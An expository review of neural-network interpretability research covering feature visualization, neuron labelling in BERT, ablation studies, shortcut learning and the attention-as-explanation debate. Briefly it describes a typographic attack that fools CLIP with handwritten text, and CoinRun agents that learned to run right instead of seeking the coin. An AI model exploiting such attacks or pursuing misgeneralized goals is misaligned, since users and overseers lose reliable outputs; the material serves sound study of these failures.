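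They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That seems too broad, because the check includes the last layer, where each unit's image has to represent a whole class, but leaves out units near the input, such as the curve detectors. It also compares all the activity in a layer, so an optimized image could show the right paws and whiskers and still fail because its surroundings are so unlike a photograph that most of the layer responds differently. Still, some of the layers that failed have units that supposedly detect parts of objects, and there a good image of a cat should have produced activity closer to what a photograph of a cat produces.

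Geirhos and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit on how well a viewer can predict a unit's activation f from the images that minimize and maximize it. Suppose the viewer knows these two images and their activations, f_min and f_max, and wants to predict f(x) for a new image x. Always guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max gives an error of at most half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. No rule based on this information can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another function with the same two images and values on which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the range. This holds even if the viewer knows that the function is a neural network trained to minimize its error on data. The viewer cannot even reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Better guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, for instance if f is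 a straight-line function of a single number.

This means that a unit's behaviour cannot, in general, be inferred from its optimal image alone. But it is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often training produces units that behave differently from what their pictures suggest, and it is compatible with the modest success of Zimmermann's participants. It also does not apply to a researcher who has measurements from the middle of the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures alongside real examples for exploration, but not to confirm a hypothesis. They add that other researchers have found ways to manipulate real examples too.

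### The meaning that changed with the corpus

Real examples avoid the strangeness of optimized images, but which examples turn up depends on the collection searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* while trying to label neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They took BERT's 768 final-layer activations for a marker at the start of each sentence, which researchers commonly use to summarize the sentence, and looked for the sentences that activated each neuron most.

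Neuron 221 seemed to respond to a simple pattern in each corpus, but the pattern differed between corpora even though the model was the same. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In a collection of novels, they showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

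To see how common this was, annotators examined sets of ten sentences from four corpora without knowing whether a set was random or contained the sentences that most strongly activated some neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space. A clear pattern is therefore not evidence that BERT has dedicated a particular neuron to anything. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

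Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbours and have something in common. The four corpora occupy separate regions of the space, so a different group of neighbours lies furthest out in each. Over-eager annotators also contributed. One found 1.6 patterns per direction, while another found 0.56.

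Some directions in BERT did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often each common word appeared. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, the count rose or fell steadily through the five groups in all four corpora. Chance would produce this in 1.7% of pairs for a single corpus and almost never for all four. But looking at the ten top sentences is a poor way to find meaningful directions, because sentences contain many concepts, and the concepts those ten happen to share may not be what the direction represents.

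The remedy takes little effort, and some later work has adopted it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that promote one particular next word, using the prompts that activate them most strongly and that come from at least two parts of a large mixed collection of text. These prompts don't show how the neurons behave at lower activations. Explanations that a language model writes for a neuron from its top examples have the same limitation.

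### Curves, tested across the whole range

The best-supported pictures of units come from researchers who also measured responses away from the peak. For the curve units of InceptionV1, *Curve Detectors* includes tuning curves, which plot a unit's activation as one property of the image changes. As an image rotated, each of the ten units in the layer responded most at its preferred orientation, with activation falling smoothly on either side, and as one unit stopped activating, another started. The researchers also drew shapes that changed gradually from an angle to an arc, and the strongest activation increased with each step towards the arc. This would be expected of a unit that responds to curvature and not to any shape with a suitable orientation. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

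However, barely perceptible changes in a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations, so even a well-characterized unit responds erratically to some images close to its ideal stimulus. The tuning curves of the ten units also leave two large gaps, contrary to the claim that together they cover every orientation. Units that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill these gaps. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity in terms of a larger set of learned features, and found more curve detectors in the gaps that no single neuron had revealed. In the next layer, unit 4a:406 looked like a detector of upward curves with confusing responses at two other angles. Real examples suggested that it was detecting the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle.

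*Curve Circuits* provides strong evidence of a different kind about these responses. It uses hand-written weights to build artificial units that imitate the original ones over a range of radii and orientations, which would be unlikely to work if its account of the original units were wrong.

### Written words and CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained to match images with text. They found units that seemed to respond to a concept in whatever form it appeared. One fired for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes another, the finance neuron, which responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

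If such units treat a word and the thing it names alike, writing on an image should change how CLIP classifies it, and it does. CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs were added to the image. In an example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP gave a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times a 95.5% probability of being an iPod and a 0.2% probability of being a meerkat. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

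It was a good prediction, since few people would have expected an image classifier to fail in this way without having seen that it recognized written text. It is weaker evidence about individual neurons. OpenAI describes the attack as forcing the finance neuron to fire, but the researchers did this by adding dollar signs to the image, which presumably changed the activations of many other units too. To isolate the neuron, one could leave the dollar signs in place and reset only that neuron to its value on the clean image. If CLIP still classified the image as a piggy bank, the error would not depend on that neuron. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) does intervene on units, though in a different system, in which a language model trained only on text writes captions for images. Changing the activations of its multimodal neurons removed concepts from the captions.

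Pictures of single neurons can also mislead by omitting information that the network has. CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect that CLIP stores this information along a direction in activation space or in a more complicated arrangement.

### Do selective units matter?

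Suppose now that the picture is accurate and a unit really does respond mainly to one kind of image. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* asks whether such units matter more to the network than others. For each unit, the researchers found the class with the highest average activation, μ_max, and the average over all the other classes, μ_rest, and defined

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

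A unit whose activation averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. One that fires only for cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0. The researchers then ablated units one at a time by setting them to zero and measured how much the network's overall performance fell.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much removing it harmed performance. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095. In one that classifies small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of that effect came from the early layers. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The paper suggests that highly selective units might even hurt performance, and that studying them, or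 the images that activate them most, could be misleading.

The study behind that suggestion measured selectivity for classes, not features, a caveat sometimes missing from later discussion. A curve detector would score low on this measure because curves occur in wheels, plates and snakes, so the result has little bearing on whether such units matter.

### The same unit, two verdicts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, reproduced the weak effect on overall accuracy and then looked at each class separately. One of their networks was a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. The images that most strongly activate unit 115 in its last convolutional layer show beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and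 by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit whose pictures showed waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

The arithmetic is simple. With K classes of equal size, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in the classes:

overall drop = (drop₁ + drop₂ + … + drop_K) / K.

With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Small gains in other classes can cancel that drop, and Zhou and colleagues found such gains in classes with no obvious connection to the unit.

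The two measures can also rank units in opposite orders. If removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 40 points, and removing another lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point, the second removal does about nine times as much damage to overall accuracy (1 point against 0.11), but the first does forty times as much to the worst-hit class. A selective unit is likely to resemble the first. In the places network, higher selectivity went with less damage to overall accuracy and more damage to the worst-hit class, so the earlier paper's negative correlation and Zhou's positive one describe the same situation.

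Picking the worst of 365 classes is slightly suspect, since some class will always look bad by chance. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class for places and only 50 per class for ImageNet, where a single image is worth 2 percentage points of accuracy. They addressed most of this problem by rotating the layer's activation space at random and ablating directions in the rotated space, where some class is just as likely to look bad by chance. Ablating real units lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than ablating the random directions did.

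They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class ablating each unit would hurt most, using measurements from three copies of the network, and tested it on two others. It was right 38% of the time when it used class selectivity and 39% when it used the overlap between the unit's active regions and labelled objects such as beds. With 365 classes, this is far better than chance, but most predictions were still wrong. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) similarly notes that ablating a selective unit does not always hurt the class for which it is selective.

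The right measure depends on the claim. Someone who sees a unit's pictures of beds and concludes that the network uses the unit to recognize bedrooms has made a claim about bedrooms, which overall accuracy barely tests. Overall accuracy is the appropriate measure for the broader idea that selective units are what makes a network work, and by that measure the evidence for single units is negative. Removing units in groups gives somewhat more favorable results, as one would expect if units are redundant. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points, whereas removing ten random units barely changed it.

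### Training networks without selective units

Ablation has a built-in limitation, as Leavitt and Morcos point out. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present, so it cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. To find out, they changed the training in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a term to the quantity that the network minimizes:

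training loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity.

Discouraging selectivity (negative α) left accuracy largely intact and in some cases improved it, while encouraging selectivity (positive α) lowered accuracy. In a follow-up, networks with less selectivity were also more robust to natural corruptions of their input images.

The experiment refutes the claim that image classifiers need class-selective units. Leavitt and Morcos go further and suggest that examining selectivity in single neurons may be a misleading way to understand how networks function. This doesn't follow for a network that already has such units, because it may depend on them even if a similar network could be trained to work without them. Ablation tests for that dependence in the particular network someone wants to explain. For example, removing the bed unit that Zhou's AlexNet learned lowers the network's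 accuracy on bedrooms.

### Objects in a generator, sentiment in a language model

Interventions are easier to interpret when the output is itself a picture, as with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images instead of labelling them. Leavitt and Morcos single out GAN dissection, by David Bau and colleagues (2019), as an example of a properly strong hypothesis. Bau and colleagues identified sets of units associated with objects such as windows or people and predicted that manipulating those units would control whether the objects appeared. Editing the units did add objects to generated scenes or remove them, so the evidence went beyond correlation. However, this result supports a claim about sets of units, and a picture of one unit would not have been enough to establish it.

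In the best-known case from language, Alec Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 that a network trained only to predict text had developed a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed the neuron's value while the network generated text, the sentiment of the text changed accordingly. But when Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron in 2019, the network's ability to detect and label sentiment hardly changed, according to Leavitt and Morcos. This suggests that the information the network used to detect sentiment was not confined to that neuron.

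These results are compatible. Setting the neuron's value shows that it can influence what the network writes, even though other neurons carry enough information about sentiment for the labelling task when it is removed. The intact network may still use the neuron for that task, since other parts may compensate when it is missing. The case may also not be typical of language models. In a study by Dalvi and colleagues that Leavitt and Morcos also cite, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

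The outcomes below keep claims about what a unit responds to apart from claims about whether a network depends on it.

| Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images help people predict how a unit reacts to occlusion | Response | Confirmed, by a small margin |
| They help more than photographs do | Response | Refuted |
| Optimized images for a class activate the same units as photographs of it | Response | Refuted for the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers |
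| BERT's neuron 221 responds to questions about songs | Response | Refuted outside the Quora questions |
| InceptionV1's curve units respond to curves at a preferred orientation | Response | Confirmed |
| The ten curve units cover all orientations | Response | Revised: other units and directions fill the gaps |
| CLIP's finance neuron responds to money in pictures and in writing | Response | Confirmed |
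| The finance neuron causes the piggy-bank error | Dependence | Untested on the neuron itself |
| Class-selective units matter more to overall accuracy | Dependence | Refuted for single units |
| AlexNet depends on its bed unit to recognize bedrooms | Dependence | Confirmed |
| Image classifiers need class-selective units | Dependence | Refuted by retraining |
| Sets of units in a GAN control whether objects appear | Dependence | Confirmed |
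| The sentiment neuron can change the sentiment of generated text | Dependence | Confirmed |
| The network needs the sentiment neuron to label sentiment | Dependence | Refuted |

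## What a network relies on: tests that change the data

Removing the bed unit from Zhou's AlexNet makes the network worse at recognizing bedrooms, but the unit might respond to pillows rather than beds, since the same photographs contain both. Changing the photographs can help show which object the unit responds to.

### Why ordinary data cannot separate two cues

Call the cues A and B, and suppose that every training image contains both or neither. A network that answers "yes" to the first kind and "no" to the second could have learned any of these rules:

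| Rule | Both cues | Neither | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Use B | yes | no | no | yes |
| Either is enough | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Require both | yes | no | no | no |

The rules agree on the first two columns, which cover all ordinary data, so accuracy on such data cannot show which rule the network learned. A gallery of top-activating examples cannot either, because every image in it has both cues or neither. A heatmap might help if the cues lie in different parts of the image and the method highlights only what the network uses, but the watermark experiments give reason to doubt the second condition. If the cues share the same pixels, as a cat's shape and fur largely do, even a perfect heatmap would not separate them.

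The rules differ in the last two columns, so researchers have to make images that fit those columns. In a cue-removal experiment, they remove one cue and measure how much accuracy falls. In a cue-conflict experiment, they combine cue A from one class with cue B from another and record which class the network chooses. They can also retrain on data in which the cues vary independently, but the results then describe a different network, as with remove-and-retrain.

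### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps from left to right, avoiding enemies and buzzsaws, until it reaches a coin. The game generates a new layout for each level but always puts the coin at the far end. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, so an agent that learns to seek coins would score the same as one that learns to run to the right.

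In 2020 a team led by Jacob Hilton examined a CoinRun agent whose network outputs a probability for each action (the policy) and a value estimate, which is roughly the chance of finishing the level. The team compressed the 32 channels of one layer into a few directions and named each direction after the image patches that activated it most. They then used Integrated Gradients to colour each screen according to how these directions affected the value estimate. By this measure, coins usually raised the estimate and enemies lowered it.

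To test the hazard features, they edited the weights so that the next layer received nothing along a chosen direction v. If a is the list of activations at one position in the image, the next layer now received

a − (a·v / ‖v‖²) v.

Each edited agent played 10,000 levels. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes hardly changed. Removing the direction for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Losses to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can turn round.

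For comparison, the team changed the game itself by making the buzzsaws invisible, and the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit therefore produced (12.76 − 0.37)/(32.20 − 0.37), or about 39%, of the extra losses that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. The agent does use the feature to avoid buzzsaws, but it must have other ways of detecting them. Without this comparison, the thirty-fold rise in failures after the edit could easily have been mistaken for proof that the team had found the whole mechanism.

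They did not edit out the coin direction. The evidence that the agent valued coins came from the coloured screens and one suggestive accident. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall as the coin always was, raised the value estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, moved the coin. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place and then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents avoided hazards as skilfully as before, but they mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent that Hilton's team had published did the same.

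*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), a fuller study, added a control for luck. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers measured how often this happened when the coin was invisible. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often when it was visible, so they were not completely indifferent to it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The network could evidently learn to seek coins, but the original training data did not require it to.

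The value estimate has to be judged separately from the policy, because the coloured screens depicted only the estimate. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimate on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. It was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The value estimate had become tied to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Even a correct explanation of what raises the value estimate would therefore have been a poor guide to where this agent goes.

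The role of the coin feature in Hilton's own network is less clear. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the team's tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally lost its positive colouring. No single direction represented coins any more, and some directions mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. Jbkjr and Langosco called these feature results somewhat inconclusive.

In the comments, Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had two objections to the analysis of its features. First, his team had trained the agent on the original CoinRun, which displays the agent's velocity as grey squares in a corner of the screen, whereas the altered levels came from a later version without the squares. The altered levels therefore differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. Second, jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered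 levels both to choose the directions and to measure their influence. The old coin direction might still have affected the value estimate, but too weakly to be among those chosen. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their influence on altered ones.

Both objections are valid, but neither is a reason to think that agents trained this way seek the coin. The mismatch between versions does not affect the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained themselves, and the choice of directions does not affect where an agent runs.

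In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, ran a similar test on VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft and begins by chopping down trees. They made a villager in brown clothes stand still under a canopy of leaves. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a trunk. They also show that a single episode of a changed scene is weak evidence, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. One odd behaviour they saw on their first attempt took more than 500 further episodes to recur.

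### Cat shape, elephant skin

Early visualizations of image classifiers often highlighted parts of objects in the later layers. This fitted a popular account in which a network combines edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into the shape of a whole car. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) calls this the shape hypothesis and contrasts it with a texture hypothesis. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as AlexNet and InceptionV1.) Some earlier findings supported the texture hypothesis. For instance, networks limited to small patches of a photograph still did surprisingly well on ImageNet.

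The first tests removed cues from the images. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing because it has never seen one, so these results did not show that the networks needed texture.

They therefore turned to conflict. A technique called style transfer let them repaint one image with the texture of another, so that a cat, for example, had elephant skin. They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, using only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

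shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. Evidently, a network with units that respond to curves does not necessarily classify objects by their outlines.

Geirhos and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, so the preference for texture was not built into the architecture.

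In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the test with conflict images for several reasons. The "textures" included colours and pieces of shape. A bottle texture, for instance, was a picture of many bottles. Style transfer spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on looked like silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

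Burgert and colleagues also removed cues, but their altered photographs stayed closer to the originals. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape (the form of an object's parts) by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. The figures below are the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

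| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that better training greatly reduces their dependence on local shape. The second conclusion is secure because both versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture.

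The first conclusion is shakier, because the treatments differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, a smoothing filter nearly the same as the one used here left about 52% of the texture in place, while the 6×6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Part of the original contrast with people also holds in the table. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy, while the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%.

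Tests that put texture and shape in conflict measure something different from tests that remove one of them. Imagine a network that gives a class 2 points if the image has its texture and 1 point if it has its shape, and picks the class with the most points. It gives elephant 2 points and cat 1 for an image of a cat with elephant skin, so it chooses by texture whenever the two conflict. But if someone removes the texture from an ordinary cat photograph, cat still has 1 point and every other class has 0, so accuracy does not fall. The network is therefore totally biased towards texture by the first test, even though the second shows no dependence on it. Much of the dispute is about which of these results the phrase "biased towards texture" should describe.

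The quality of the conflict images is a separate problem. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the cues in them. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers also criticize the shape bias score for being a ratio, since a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

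Kim and colleagues' replacement benchmark has 6,000 images, with shape cues from categories such as hourglasses and texture cues from categories such as brain coral. It measures how high the correct label ranks among all the network's possible answers. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on this benchmark, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. However, Kim and colleagues selected the categories and cleaned up the images so that people and networks could easily recognize both kinds of cue. A score near one half may therefore partly reflect how well they balanced the images. They also fault the measure that Burgert and colleagues used, so the critics of the texture verdict disagree about what should replace it.

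The verdict on texture is contested, but the tests support the original pictures fairly well. The pictures showed parts of objects, and disrupting those parts did the most damage. The inference from parts to a reliance on overall shape was weak. Shuffling a 3×3 grid can hardly test that inference, because even people, who supposedly do rely on overall shape, lost only 3.5% of their accuracy.

### Shortcuts first seen in heatmaps

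Changing the data is easier when a heatmap has already suggested what to change. The best-known example involves a horse classifier and a watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems that label photographs, a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of system that summarizes small image patches statistically and applies a linear rule to the result. The two systems recognized horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.60% and 80.45%.

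The LRP heatmaps for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized a horse, while the deep network's answer did not change. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

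These edits provide evidence that the heatmap alone could not, because LRP can highlight watermarks that a network ignores. LRP did not highlight the tag for the deep network, which is some further reassurance, although the researchers used different LRP rules for the two systems. They show the effect on example photographs and do not report how often erasing the tag changes the answer. The classifier that used the shortcut was also not a neural network, so this famous success provides little evidence about how reliably heatmaps explain neural networks.

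The deep network also had a shortcut. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels along their borders. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers found this only when a program grouped the heatmaps for each class by similarity and the aeroplane heatmaps fell into distinct clusters. Inspecting heatmaps by eye had not revealed it. Changing the padding method then strongly affected the network's output.

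The chest X-ray case involves neural networks and has better controls. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources then matches the diagnosis exactly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this arrangement with 408 positive images, collected mainly from scientific publications and websites, and more than 112,000 negative images from a single American hospital. Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models, so the failure was not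 limited to one training run.

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the laterality markers, the letters that distinguish a patient's left from right. The two sources used different styles of marker. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the odds by about a million.

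They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, a control that the horse experiment lacked. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. They then tested the shoulders, which tended to be nearer the top edge in positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches raised them more.

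The networks may still have learned some real signs of disease from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and it changed how opaque the lungs looked as well as altering the markers. Real signs of disease were therefore available to learn, though the researchers estimate that only a minority of the networks' performance came from such signs. A network can also perform well at a new hospital while relying on shortcuts. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data too, so a network could have relied on it there without losing accuracy.

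Some shortcuts have no location for a heatmap to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study of COVID-19 X-ray collections, used networks trained to detect one kind of shortcut at a time. In COVIDx, a widely available collection, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast, but three collections assembled by medical professionals had no such differences. This method can reveal an available shortcut before anyone trains a diagnostic network on the data, but an experiment like the marker swap is needed to determine whether a particular network relies on it.

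| Claim | What the researchers changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The CoinRun agent detects buzzsaws through the labelled feature | Weights, with invisible buzzsaws for comparison | Revised: it also has other ways |
| Agents trained with the coin at the end seek the coin | Position of the coin | Refuted, apart from a slight effect |
| The coin raises the value estimate | Presence of the coin | Refuted for Langosco and colleagues' agent; unresolved for Hilton's |
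| Image classifiers build whole shapes from parts | Texture, and arrangement of pieces | Revised: parts matter, with little evidence for whole shapes |
| ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture | Conflicting cues; reduced cues | Contested |
| The Fisher vector classifier uses the horse tag | Tag erased or added | Confirmed on example images |
| The deep network uses padding to recognize aeroplanes | Method of padding | Confirmed |
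| COVID-19 networks use markers and shoulder position | Markers swapped, shoulders moved | Confirmed, against random patches |

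## Attention maps as explanations

Most heatmaps come from a method applied to a trained network. An attention map seems more likely to explain the network's answer, because the network computes the weights in the map and uses them to produce that answer. Researchers have tested this idea by shuffling the weights, setting them to zero and removing whole attention heads.

### From scores to output

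An attention head gives every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query q with each key kⱼ and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1:

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d
aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ),

where d is the length of the query list. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. An attention map displays the weights a and leaves out the values v.

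Suppose that a head processes the words "dull film", followed by a marker that separates one text from the next.

| Token | Score | Weight | Size of value | Weight × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 3 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| "dull" | 1 | 0.11 | 4 | 0.46 |
| "film" | 0 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 |

The map would show a thick line to the separator and a faint one to "dull", yet the separator accounts for less than 2% of the last column and "dull" for 83%. The separator's large weight does reduce the head's output, because the weights must sum to 1 and a large one keeps the others small. Without it, the two words would contribute about six times as much.

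BERT appears to direct attention to separator tokens when that attention has little effect on its output. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, two of them separators, the separators would get about 1/64 of it. From layer 5 onwards, small changes to these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. This would be expected if the separators' value vectors were close to zero, because the derivative of a head's output with respect to a token's attention weight is that token's value vector (∂o/∂aⱼ = vⱼ). Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to a separator when its usual function does not apply. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the size of the transformed vectors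 as well as the weights.

### The dispute over text classifiers

The best-known argument about attention concerns an older design, in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. If the word "waste" has a large weight in a film review, a reader might conclude that the model rated the review negative because of that word.

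Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that treating attention weights as an explanation of a prediction depends on two premises. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the effect of deleting a word. Very different weights should also change the prediction, since otherwise they would explain the original prediction equally well. Jain and Wallace tested both premises on seven classification tasks, including film reviews, news articles and hospital notes, as well as on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

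Neither premise held consistently. For recurrent models, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the model's output of 0.01. Shuffling often made little difference even when one word had a very large weight. Patients the model classified as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words in their notes revealed the diagnosis.

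In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had found alternative attention weights separately for each text, whereas a network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

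Simple algebra supports the second objection. Suppose the final layer assigns a score cₜ to the hidden state of word t, and the prediction depends on Σ aₜcₜ, where aₜ is the attention weight on that word. A small change δ to the weights does not change the prediction as long as Σ δₜ = 0 and Σ δₜcₜ = 0. The film reviews average 179 tokens, so these are only two constraints on about 179 numbers. Alternative weights are therefore bound to exist, so finding some proves very little.

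The shuffling results are harder to dismiss. If one word has most of the weight and moving that weight to a random word hardly changes the sum, the scores cₜ must be similar. Nearly every hidden state then already contains the prediction, and there is no particular reason to treat the highlighted word as its source.

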